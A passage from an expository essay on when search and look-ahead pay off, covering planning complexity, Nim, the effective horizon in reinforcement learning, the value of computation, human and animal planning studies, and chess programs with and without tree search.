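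Testing programs on random instances doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the result depends on how one generates the instances. Helmert describes a study by Tom Bylander in which most of the random planning tasks were solved by a trivial method that keeps taking any action that increases the number of goals achieved. Helmert considers this method useless for every interesting application. Jussi Rintanen instead generated random tasks from a region where hard instances are concentrated. A planner that translates the whole task into a logic problem easily outperformed FF, a planner that relies on heuristics, on those tasks, although FF usually wins by a huge margin on the competition problems.

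Helmert considers the competition problems the closest available approximation to real applications, but warns that programmers designed planners such as FF with some of them in mind. For a trained network, the relevant instances are the ones in its training data, which may typically be much easier than the worst case.

### Opponents

A ten-move plan for a puzzle is a list of ten moves. Against an opponent, a player needs an answer to every possible reply at every turn. If the opponent has thirty legal replies each time, a complete strategy for ten moves may have to cover about 20 trillion situations.

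In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that working out who wins from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve in exponential time, and no fast method for it can exist. NP-hardness is a weaker result because it leaves open whether a fast method exists. Like the results for puzzles, the proof concerns perfect play on boards of growing size, so it doesn't show how much search a player needs to beat a human on an ordinary board.

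An opponent doesn't always make search necessary. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Charles Bouton published a formula for perfect play in 1901. The player writes the size of each heap in binary and makes a move that leaves an even number of ones in every column.

Take heaps of 3, 4 and 6:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
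|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fours column and the twos column each contain two 1s, but the ones column contains only one. Removing one object from the heap of 3 leaves 2, or 010 in binary, and makes every column even. The opponent's next move changes one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the player can always make all the columns even again. If the opponent takes the whole heap of 6, for example, the player reduces the 4 to 2 and leaves two equal heaps. The player who keeps the columns even eventually takes the last object, because an empty table has no 1s in any column and so only that player can leave it.

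This is the only winning move of the thirteen legal ones, and the other twelve lose against correct play, yet the player never has to consider what the opponent might do. With ten heaps of 1,000 objects each, there are about 10³⁰ possible positions, but to use the formula the player only has to write ten binary numbers and check ten columns.

But training won't necessarily find a formula just because one exists. In Nim, heaps of 2, 4 and 6 lose for the player to move while heaps of 3, 4 and 6 win, so positions that look almost the same can have opposite values. A rule that ignores the binary ones column can't tell these positions apart, even if it handles the other columns perfectly.

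### Local minima and traps

Most tasks fall between Nim, which has an exact formula, and the hash, which offers no guidance at all. They allow an estimate that is right most of the time, and the amount of search they need depends on where that estimate is wrong.

FF estimates how many actions remain before the goal by ignoring the harmful effects of actions. For instance, after a truck drives from one town to another, the estimate treats it as being in both towns. If a truck has to drive to a parcel, load it, drive to the parcel's destination and unload it, the estimate starts at four and falls by one with each correct action, so a planner can always choose an action that lowers it.

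FF can reach a local minimum, a situation short of the goal from which no neighbouring situation has a lower estimate. It then examines situations two actions away, then three, and so on until it finds one with a lower estimate, moves there and starts again. How much it searches depends on how far away that situation is. In the maze whose wrong turnings all closed within three junctions, a walker likewise never had to look more than three junctions ahead, however long the maze was.

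Jörg Hoffmann, who developed FF with Bernhard Nebel, proved that in many standard planning domains an ideal version of this estimate produces no local minima, or only ones with a way out within a fixed number of steps. The ideal estimate is NP-hard to compute, so FF uses an approximation. Helmert notes that FF is provably fast in many of the competition domains. He also found that hill-climbing with an even simpler guide, the number of goals not yet achieved, stays within a constant factor of the shortest plan in nearly all the competition domains where a fast method can.

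In a game, an estimate can fail because one reply refutes an otherwise reasonable move. Suppose White opens a chess game by moving the pawn in front of the king's bishop one square, and Black replies by moving the king's pawn two squares. White can still play a normal game, but if White now moves the king's knight's pawn two squares, one of Black's 30 legal replies is checkmate. A player who averaged over those replies might think the pawn move was safe, because the other 29 don't end the game. A player using minimax, which assumes the best reply, would reject the move after looking two moves ahead.

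In 2010, Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman studied shallow traps, in which a move gives the opponent a forced win within a few moves. They found that these traps are common in chess, even in games between grandmasters, but unlikely in Go, and that a standard version of Monte Carlo tree search often missed traps that minimax search detected. Because Monte Carlo tree search initially gives most replies only a few trials, it can take a long time to discover that one of them wins by force. Shallow traps therefore favour a search that checks every line of play a few moves deep over one that follows a few promising lines much further. This may help explain why minimax produced champion programs in chess but only weak ones in Go.

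### A lock that gives no clues

A combination lock shows even more clearly than the maze that a little search can be no better than none. Suppose a lock requires ten choices in a row, with four options each, and opens only if all ten are correct. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. A searcher who could simulate the lock perfectly and looked nine steps ahead from the start would examine 262,144 sequences and find the lock still shut after every one. The searcher would have to look ten steps ahead to find the combination.

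The difficulty comes from the lack of clues. If the lock clicked after each correct choice, a person could try the options at each step and open it after at most forty trials. Suppose instead that it displayed only the number of correct choices, after all ten had been made. The person could choose the first option, make the other nine choices at random and note the score. The average score would be 1 + 9/4 = 3.25 with the correct first option and 2.25 with a wrong one. About fifty attempts with each option would make the difference clear, so the person could find the whole combination in roughly 4 × 50 × 10 = 2,000 attempts. Random attempts would therefore show whether the first choice was correct, even though the score appeared only after the tenth.

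### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan turned this idea into a measure in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023). They wanted to know why reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, works well in some environments and fails completely in others. Most standard algorithms begin by acting more or less at random, and worst-case theory predicts that learning this way will take an exponentially long time.

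The analysis starts from the values of actions under a random policy, which picks every action with equal probability. The value of an action under this policy is the average total reward from taking that action and then acting at random until the end. An agent that acts greedily on these values always chooses the action with the highest value. This looks like a poor strategy, because the agent chooses each action as if all its later actions will be random.

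The effective horizon is based on a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). Suppose an environment lasts T steps and offers A actions at each step. To choose its first action, GORP tries every sequence of k actions. It follows each sequence with random actions until the end, repeats this m times, and averages the total reward. It then adopts the first action of the sequence with the highest average and repeats the whole procedure for the next step. Over all T steps, this requires

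T² · Aᵏ · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

steps of experience. For each depth k, let m_k be the smallest number of random continuations that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is then

H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

If no number of continuations is enough at some depth, that depth counts as infinite.

Both parts of the sum matter. Suppose there are four actions and ten steps. If looking one step ahead requires 64 random continuations for each action, the sum is 1 + log₄ 64 = 4. If looking two steps ahead requires only 4 continuations for each two-action sequence, the sum is 2 + log₄ 4 = 3. If no other depth gives a lower total, the effective horizon is 3, and GORP needs 10² × 4³ = 6,400 steps of experience.

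The ten-step lock shows why the definition includes the number of continuations. Random choices open the lock once in 262,144 attempts after the correct first option, and never after any other. The random policy's values therefore rank the correct option first, but an algorithm would need so many attempts to detect this that the effective horizon is about ten, the full length of the task. The effective horizon is much shorter for the lock that displays a score at the end. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise found that delaying all rewards to the end of a task need not increase the effective horizon.

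To test the measure on more realistic tasks, the researchers collected 155 deterministic environments, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The collection, called BRIDGE, contains shortened versions of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a set of generated video games, and 33 small grid worlds. They used a program to list every reachable situation in each environment, up to tens of millions, so they could calculate exact values. They then trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for five million steps in each environment and recorded whether it found an optimal policy.

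| Is greedy choice on the random policy's values optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

Greedy choice was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO succeeded in 77% of those and 29% of the others, so the property is a useful, though far from perfect, guide to where PPO succeeds. Some of the 24 environments where greedy choice was optimal but PPO failed may resemble the lock, where the ranking is correct but the differences are too small for an algorithm to detect.

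The effective horizon accounts for this. By setting the best threshold on the experience it implies, Laidlaw and colleagues predicted whether PPO would succeed with 86% accuracy, although they chose the threshold on the same environments. Predictions based on the theoretical worst case were only 63% accurate, hardly better than the 61% from always predicting success. Among the environments PPO solved, the effective horizon's estimates of the experience needed had a rank correlation of 0.81 with what PPO actually needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst case. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, for example, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The worst case would require about 10²⁵ steps of experience, but PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

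The results were weaker when the researchers added rewards to guide learning in the grid worlds. The effective horizon predicted the change in PPO's learning time better than an alternative measure that counts rewards only within a limited window (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.20). For DQN, another standard algorithm, the alternative measure was the better predictor (0.70 against 0.35).

The effective horizon also depends on what the learner already knows. If it starts with a policy trained on human play or a similar task, the continuations are no longer random, and less look-ahead may be enough. AlphaZero's value function helps in a similar way, because better estimates of what happens beyond the edge of the tree make extending the tree less important.

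### Environments with an element of chance

GORP has to return to exactly the same situation and try something else, which is often impossible when chance is involved. Chance also makes a fixed list of actions inadequate, because the agent has to respond to what happens. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the measure to such cases in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They added a 25% chance at every step that the environment would repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

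In more than half of the modified environments, acting greedily on the random policy's values achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. In many others, two to five levels of look-ahead were enough to reach that threshold, counting the greedy choice as the first level. Each further level assumes that the agent will choose the best action for one more step before acting at random.

For these environments, they define the effective horizon as the smallest value, over all depths k that lead to an optimal policy, of

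k + log_A(1/Δ²)

Δ is the smallest difference in value, across all situations, between the best action and the next best, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With four actions, one level of look-ahead and a smallest difference of 1/8, the sum is 1 + log₄ 64 = 4. If the smallest difference were 1/16, the sum would be 5, and learning could take about four times as much experience.

They also built a learning algorithm, SQIRL, that explores only at random and trains a neural network to estimate the values after a few levels of look-ahead. SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the environments where PPO and DQN both found one, and in none of those where both failed. This suggests that PPO and DQN usually succeed in environments where a little look-ahead is enough to learn from.

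### Learning a task and carrying it out

The effective horizon measures how hard a task is to learn by trial and error, not whether search would help a trained system at run time. A task can be hard to learn even though search wouldn't help once it is learned, and the reverse is also possible. The ten-step lock has the longest possible effective horizon, but once someone has discovered the combination, they only need to remember ten choices to open it again. Similarly, each BRIDGE environment always starts from the same situation and contains no element of chance, so an agent can simply learn a sequence of actions, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out.

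SQIRL shows how look-ahead can be amortised, meaning it is done during training so that it isn't needed at run time. If a task requires three levels of look-ahead, SQIRL works through them one at a time during training and fits a network to the results. When it later has to act, it picks the action with the highest value estimated by the network, with no need to compare sequences of actions.

A short effective horizon doesn't make search useless either. The measure doesn't account for generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one situation to a similar one, so it can't be used to predict how well a trained network will handle new situations. Chess and Go programs still play better with search, even after very successful training. A maze has the same effective horizon whether an agent will walk through it a million times or only once. But an agent that keeps returning to the same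 maze can memorise the route, while one that faces a new maze on every visit has to find its way again.

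## Theory and behavioural studies of when thinking repays its cost

Someone who faces a new maze on every visit has to find the way each time, but might still do better to guess at some junctions, because the time spent working out where a passage leads may be worth more than avoiding a wrong turn. The value of computation is how much further thinking is expected to improve the chosen action, minus the value of the time and effort it takes. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea around 1991 as part of rational metareasoning, a framework for deciding how a system should use limited resources. The framework treats a computation as an action, to be taken only when its expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it requires (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025, *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*).

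### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two options. Action A is worth 0.50, and the agent's estimate for action B is 0.45. An agent that acts at once picks A. If it looks ahead first, it will find that B is worth 0.70 with probability 0.2 and 0.3875 otherwise, which averages out at 0.45. In the first case it switches to B, and in the second it stays with A, so the expected result after thinking is

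0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.54

Thinking gains 0.04, so it pays only if it costs less than that. In general,

value of computation = E[max Q′(a)] − max Q(a) − c

where Q(a) is the present estimate for action *a*, Q′(a) is the estimate after thinking, E is the average over what thinking might reveal, and c is the cost.

Thinking helps only when it changes the agent's choice. Suppose B is worth 0.50 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The agent still estimates B at 0.45 and is still unsure of its value, but it gains nothing by thinking because B can never beat A.

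Changing one feature of the example at a time shows which tasks make thinking worthwhile. In each row, the higher value of B has probability 0.2.

| Change | B after thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 or 0.3875 | 0.04 |
| B is further behind, at 0.35 | 0.60 or 0.2875 | 0.02 |
| B is more uncertain | 0.95 or 0.325 | 0.09 |
| All values are ten times larger | 7.0 or 3.875 | 0.40 |

Thinking is worthwhile when the options are close in value, the estimates are uncertain, mistakes have serious consequences and delay does little harm. Closeness matters only when the estimates are uncertain. If the agent already knows that A is worth 0.50 and B 0.49, further thought can't improve its choice.

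Whether thinking seems worthwhile also depends on how much of it the agent considers at once. In the maze where every wrong turn reaches a dead end at the third junction, an agent that considered only whether to look one junction further would never begin to search, even though looking three junctions ahead might be well worth the effort.

### Deadlines and shared clocks

A deadline at each step can make thinking useless, or it can mean that thinking uses up little except effort. Suppose the look-ahead in the example takes three seconds and gives no partial answer. If the agent has to act within two seconds, it should take A immediately. If it has four seconds and can't save unused time for later steps, it loses only effort by thinking for three.

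Thinking can also make the agent miss a deadline. Suppose the look-ahead overruns with probability p, and the agent then gets nothing. Thinking is worth (1 − p) × 0.54, which beats 0.50 only when p is below about 7.4%.

When an agent has a fixed amount of time for many decisions, thinking about one leaves less time for the others. Suppose it faces two decisions, where thinking would gain 0.04 on the first and 0.09 on the second, but it has time to think about only one. Thinking about the first would mean giving up the 0.09 gain on the second, so the agent should decide the first quickly. If it instead has enough separate time for each decision, it should think about both and gain 0.13.

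In many models of animal and human behaviour, the value of time is the average rate of reward. A forager who finds two berries a minute gives up one berry by thinking for thirty seconds. Russek and colleagues point out that this measure doesn't suit chess, where the aim is to win before the clock runs out, not to collect rewards quickly.

A network does a fixed amount of computation in a single forward pass, whereas a language model that writes out its reasoning can do more for some questions than for others. In *Dynamic Thinker*, Wang (2025) trained an agent to choose how much computation to use. The agent packed a knapsack that holds 20 units of weight, choosing from nine items of different weights and values. It could explore a search tree before adding each item, and it learned when to stop exploring. The search was external because the tree was outside the network, but the network controlled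 how much to search.

Wang charged a small penalty for each step and tested three versions of the puzzle. In the ordinary version, a perfect packing earned a total of 1 and a nearly perfect one earned almost as much. The other two versions added a bonus of 1 or 2 for a perfect packing. The agent used the following numbers of search steps:

| Penalty per step | Ordinary version | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 2 |
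|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 19.5 |
| 0.0005 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 9.8 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 14.0 |
| 0.002 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 8.8 |

In the ordinary version, the agent cut its search by almost half as the penalty rose. With a bonus of 1, it hardly cut back over the same range. With a bonus of 2, it cut back unevenly and by more than half, but it still searched more than in the other versions at every penalty. This supports the suggestion that a demand for the best solution favours search, at least in a small puzzle with exact look-ahead. But training didn't always produce a good balance. With a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 0.008, the agent cut its search to 3.8 steps and scored 1.21 after penalties, while the best agent with a fixed amount of search scored 1.60.

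### Arbitration between habit and planning

Psychologists studied a similar choice in animals long before anyone trained networks to search. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will usually press it less if the experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness, so it seems to take account of what the lever produces. A rat trained for much longer may keep pressing, apparently from habit.

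In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain has two ways of estimating how good an action is. A model-free system stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each reward, which makes it quick to use but slow to correct. A model-based system stores what leads to what and calculates an action's value when needed. In their account, the system with the less uncertain estimate determines the choice at each decision.

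This explains why habits form late. Early in training, the stored values are based on few trials, and planning makes better use of the little the animal knows. With long experience, the stored values become reliable, while planning over many steps still accumulates errors. If the world then changes, the animal may keep trusting stored values that are out of date.

Planning can reduce uncertainty without being worthwhile. It might be more accurate than a habit but lead to the same choice, or improve the choice too little to justify the effort. Later models, including one that Mehdi Keramati, Amir Dezfouli and Payam Piray published in 2011, therefore compare the value of what planning could reveal with the time it takes.

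### A task in which planning hardly paid

For years, the standard test for distinguishing habit from planning was a two-step task that Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In one version, the player chooses between two spaceships. One flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the purple planet otherwise, and the other does the reverse. On each planet, the player chooses between two aliens. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

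When a ship makes its rarer journey and the player then finds treasure, a model-free player becomes more likely to choose the same ship again, because it led to a reward. A planner becomes more likely to choose the other ship, which usually flies to the planet where the treasure was. People's choices show a mixture of both patterns.

Players who plan should earn more on such a task, but Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found that they earned almost nothing extra. They simulated players ranging from pure habit to pure planning, with many combinations of learning speed and randomness. In every combination, reward hardly depended on the mix of habit and planning. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Dayan had reported the same problem a year earlier.

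For example, suppose the best alien on one planet gives a reward 60% of the time and the best on the other 40%. The ship that flies to the better planet 70% of the time has an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, and the other ship has 0.46. A player who always picks the worse ship therefore loses only 0.08 per trial, and a habitual player loses less because they often pick the better one.

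Kool and colleagues identified five changes that make planning more rewarding:

- Let the chances of reward range from 0 to 1. The average difference between two options then doubles, from about one sixth to one third.
- Make them drift faster. Habits can keep up with slow changes, although if the drift is too fast there is nothing stable for either method to learn.
- Make each ship always fly to the same planet, so that the planner gets what it chose. In this version there are two pairs of ships that serve the same planets, and a planner can apply what it learns with one pair to the other.
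- Put only one alien on each planet. With two, even the worse planet is likely to have a fairly good option.
- Pay a number of points that directly reflects the alien's current value, instead of treasure or nothing, so that one visit is more informative.

In simulations of all 32 combinations of the five changes, no single change made much difference, but all five together strengthened the link between planning and reward by a factor of about 230. A task can therefore require two steps of look-ahead and still give a planner little advantage if the outcomes are similar, unreliable or hard to learn.

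The researchers then recruited 406 people online and assigned about half to each task, for 125 trials. They fitted a model with a weight for planning, where 0 means pure habit and 1 means pure planning. The median weight was 0.27 in the original task and 0.48 in the new one. People who planned more earned more in the new task (correlation of 0.55), but not detectably more in the original (0.10).

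According to a regression, moving from pure habit to pure planning raised earnings from 0.52 to just over 0.522 points a trial in the original task, a gain of 0.42%, and from 0.58 to 1.25 in the new one. Kool and colleagues call the second gain 215%, but it is about 115%, since 1.25 is 215% of 0.58. The percentages also exaggerate the contrast, because the new task gave between −4 and +5 points and the original gave 0 or 1. After a correction for how many points each player's aliens gave, the gain was 0.51 points in the new task and 0.01 in the original, or about 6% and 1% of their ranges.

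People planned more where planning earned more reward, but Kool and colleagues acknowledge that reliable spaceships or the threat of losing points might have prompted planning directly. In 2017 they tested this by multiplying the rewards on some trials. People planned more on those trials in the new task, but not in the original, where planning gave no advantage. This is better evidence that people respond to the benefit of planning, because the layout of each task stayed the same while the rewards changed.

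### Thinking time in online chess

The two-step task has only a few situations, and its experimenters set the benefit of planning in advance. Russek and colleagues looked for the same sensitivity in 12.5 million chess games that people played on the website Lichess in 2019. For each position, they measured how much a player would gain by searching deeply. They asked the chess program Stockfish for its preferred move after searching to depth 1 and to depth 15, and used the deeper search to judge both. The benefit of computation is

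ΔU = U(deep move) − U(shallow move)

where U is roughly the chance of winning, between 0 and 1. In one position, the shallow search recommends taking a pawn with the queen. The deeper search finds that this allows a rook sacrifice and a forced checkmate, so the benefit of thinking is large. When both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero.

In all eleven time settings, players thought longer when ΔU was higher. As ΔU rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, which in both cases is about 1.1% of the starting time. The relationship was stronger among better players, but even for them the correlation within a game was modest, at around 0.1 to 0.2.

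A player can't know ΔU before thinking. In the example with A and B, thinking leaves the choice unchanged four times out of five but is still worth up to 0.04. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which treats each move's value after thinking as uncertain. This estimate predicted thinking time better than ΔU did, and players spent longer on positions with a high expected benefit even when the deep search confirmed the obvious move. However, it still relies on information a player wouldn't have, because the researchers used the deep search to set the uncertainty for each move.

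Press accounts from 2026 seem to suggest the opposite. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* describes a study of professional chess tournaments in which slower moves were worse on average, even in positions that engines rated equally difficult. Silicon Canals reports the same pattern within games, but adds that players with more time overall made better moves.

Both findings can be true because players choose when to stop thinking. Suppose that in some positions a player moves after five seconds and is right 90% of the time. In others, three moves look equally good, and a minute's thought raises the chance of finding the best one from 40% to 60%. The slow moves are worse than the fast ones, even though thinking improved them. Adjusting for an engine's rating of difficulty won't remove this effect if a position is harder for that player than for most. Comparing players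 who have different amounts of time is therefore a better test of whether thinking helps than comparing fast and slow moves.

### Practice and planning depth

Thinking longer doesn't necessarily mean looking further ahead. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) estimates depth by fitting a model to each person's moves in a simpler game, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The model scores a position by its features, follows the most promising moves, drops the poor ones and sometimes leaves out a feature. Its planning depth is the length of the sequence of moves that it rates best for both sides.

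Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, even though they were playing faster. Their strength rose by about 90 Elo points, a lead that predicts a score of about 63%. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones.

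In another experiment, thirty people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned further ahead when they had more time, but they didn't play better. According to the model, this may be because they also overlooked more features with 20 seconds, so they judged positions less well and lost the benefit of looking further ahead.

Estimates of how many moves ahead players search depend on the model. This one gave four to six moves for most players, more than they themselves reported and more than earlier studies had found. One reason is that the model stops searching at random times, often long after its choice has settled. Adding a rule that ends the search once the choice is unlikely to change lowers the estimates, but they still rise with practice.

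In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) relate the study to an old debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The two may be hard to separate. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that stronger players were better at reconstructing the features used in the researchers' model, and suggested that quicker recognition lets experts evaluate more positions in the same time. Better heuristics would then speed up search instead of replacing it.

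People also seem to adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants traced a path through a grid on their phones, collecting every gem without visiting any point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time was enough in some grids but led to a dead end in others, where the player had to plan up to eight gems ahead. Participants tended to start with a plan about as deep as the problem required.

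People may hardly search at all when a game is new to them, since deep search is of limited use to someone who can't yet tell a good position from a bad one. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) compared a model that searches about five moves deep, based on van Opheusden's, with one that runs a few quick simulations and no deep search. The simpler model matched newcomers' decisions and judgements better.

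### Prey in open and cluttered habitats

Mugan and MacIver (2020) used simulations in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* to study where planning would help an animal survive. A prey animal had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety while a predator, on average one and a half times as fast, tried to catch it. The predator chased the prey directly three quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random.

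The planning prey used Monte Carlo tree search before each step, examining 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 future states. With four directions at each step, six moves give 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences, so even 5,000 states covered only about six moves. Safety was at least fourteen moves away. The habitual prey picked a route that had succeeded before and followed it to the end.

The researchers varied how far the prey could see in open habitats. More planning improved survival mainly when the prey could see far enough to notice the predator early. Even then, habit did about as well as planning with 5,000 states, because nearly all successful escapes followed the edge of the grid.

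The researchers then let the prey see any distance but added obstacles that blocked the view, at ten densities with 20 random layouts each. Survival and the benefit of examining more states both peaked at intermediate densities, where open patches lay next to cover. Planning clearly outperformed habit there because the prey could hide, wait or double back, and the best choice depended on what the predator did. In dense clutter, few routes were available, so planning again did no better than habit.

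Planning also depended on good information. When Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's sight to between one and five squares in the habitats with the most varied escape routes, planning did no better than habit did with unlimited sight. The prey kept losing track of the predator, so it had to plan for an average over all the places the predator might be.

However, survival rates did not differ significantly between prey that planned at every step and a hybrid prey. The hybrid followed habits in poorly connected areas and planned when it entered or crossed well-connected ones, where many routes met. This fits the value of computation, since planning doesn't help where only one route is any good.

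The comparison puts learned rules at a disadvantage, because the habitual prey could not react to the predator after setting off. A better rule would choose each move from the positions of both animals. When the predator is in view, there are at most 225 × 224 = 50,400 pairs of positions, few enough to store in a table. The simulations therefore show that flexible responses help in intermediate habitats, but not that an animal would need search to produce them. The researchers also gave the planner an accurate model of the predator, which a real animal would have to learn, and the predator did not plan.

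### Inferring search from behaviour

The same difficulty affects the two-step task. A player could reproduce the planner's pattern without working out what either ship is worth, by choosing the same ship after a common journey with treasure or a rare journey without it, and switching otherwise. Akam, Costa and Dayan warned about such strategies in 2015. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the task by trial and error, using a model-free method. The trained network behaved like a planner even with its weights fixed. Its choices alone could not show whether it had learned to plan or had learned something closer to these stay-or-switch rules.

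Thinking times have a similar limitation. A chess player who slows down whenever several pieces are under attack might spend more time where search is valuable without estimating its value. Russek and colleagues do not claim that people explicitly calculate whether more thinking is worthwhile, only that their behaviour approximates the result of doing so.

Combining several kinds of behaviour can narrow the possible explanations of how people choose moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted their model to people's moves, then used it to predict how long they took and where they looked. In ten players, the empty squares the model visited during its search correlated with those the players looked at, at 0.54 on average. A stored table of moves would not predict this, though a player might look at a square without working out the consequences of playing there.

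Recordings from the brain provide more direct evidence. Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from the hippocampus of rats in a maze, where the activity of certain cells normally indicates the animal's location. When a rat paused at a choice point, the location that this activity represented moved ahead of it, first down one path and then down the other. That is evidence of look-ahead along more than one line. To count as search, the rat would also have to evaluate the two paths and let the comparison decide which way it went. (A recurrent network that learns when to imagine routes, discussed with the networks trained on mazes, allows a closer test.)

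## Experiments that give game-playing programs and agents more or less search

An experimenter can set exactly how much a program searches while keeping everything else the same, which isn't possible with a person or an animal. The search in these experiments is external, so they mostly test whether search improves results.

### One ply more

A ply is one move by one player. Around 1980, Ken Thompson ran matches between copies of his chess machine Belle that were identical except that one searched a ply deeper. The deeper copy usually took between 70% and 85% of the points. On the Elo scale, a player with a lead of D points should score

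1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

so an extra ply was worth roughly 150 to 300 points. The matches lasted only twenty games each, which makes the figures rough, but the deeper copy won at every depth Thompson tried. This supports Kees's remark that chess rewards a little search and then rewards a little more.

Even with the standard method of skipping moves that cannot change the result, each extra ply multiplies the work by five or six, so searching four plies deeper takes about 900 times as long. If a ply adds 200 points, doubling the computer's speed adds only about 80.

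The gain from each extra ply also shrinks eventually. Researchers saw this early in checkers and Othello, but in chess the deeper-searching program seemed to keep taking about 80% of the points however deep both programs searched. In 1997, Andreas Junghanns, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed that returns diminish in chess too, and that the many mistakes programs made at depths up to nine plies had hidden the effect. A long game gives the deeper-searching program many chances to exploit a mistake, so it can keep winning by the same margin even when each extra ply removes fewer mistakes than the last.

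### Trees on which deeper search plays worse

Around 1980, Dana Nau showed that on some game trees, which he called pathological, a minimax program becomes more likely to choose a wrong move as it looks further ahead.

Suppose, for example, that every position offers two moves, the true values of different positions are unrelated, and the program's evaluation misjudges one position in ten. A position is lost for the player to move only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent can win. To recognise a lost position by looking one ply ahead, the program must judge both of those positions correctly, which it does 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, compared with 90% if it judged the original position directly. Looking ahead slightly improves its accuracy on won positions, where it needs to find only one good move, but not enough to compensate. If 61.8% of positions are wins for the player to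 move, the proportion that stays the same from one level of such a tree to the next, the overall error rate rises from 10% with no look-ahead to about 12% after one ply, 14% after two and 16% after three.

Chess engines don't have this problem, and the usual explanation is that neighbouring positions resemble each other. A player who is a queen ahead will still be ahead by a queen after most moves, so errors in one branch are less likely to overturn a sound judgement. Judea Pearl pointed out in 1983 that early endings also help. The value of a checkmate is certain, and the forced wins that create traps in chess are endings of this kind. The benefit of deeper search therefore depends on both the game's rules and the evaluation used where the search stops.

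### Strong programs without their tree search

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, had a rating of 5,185 on DeepMind's scale in 2017 when it searched for five seconds a move. Its network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability without any tree search, had a rating of 3,055. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. That figure is too small to check by direct play, but the gap is clearly very large.

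The network alone was still a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, had a rating of 3,144 with search. After two years of improvements in training, a network was nearly as strong without any search at run time.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. The players included AlphaZero and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, each with and without tree search, as well as Stockfish and the researchers' own network, described below.

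| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2,299 | 95.4% |
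| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Tree search raised AlphaZero's rating by 693 points over its policy network, and Leela's by 566. The gains over the value networks were smaller, at 478 and 440 points, but "value network only" already includes one ply of external look-ahead. A value network only rates positions, so a program has to rate the position after each legal move to choose one.

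### A chess network trained on a search engine's verdicts

AlphaZero trains its network to imitate its own search. Ruoss and colleagues tested how far a network could imitate a different and stronger search, Stockfish's. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a given move, and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers to predict the estimate from the position and the move. The training data did not include the lines of play Stockfish had examined to reach its estimates.

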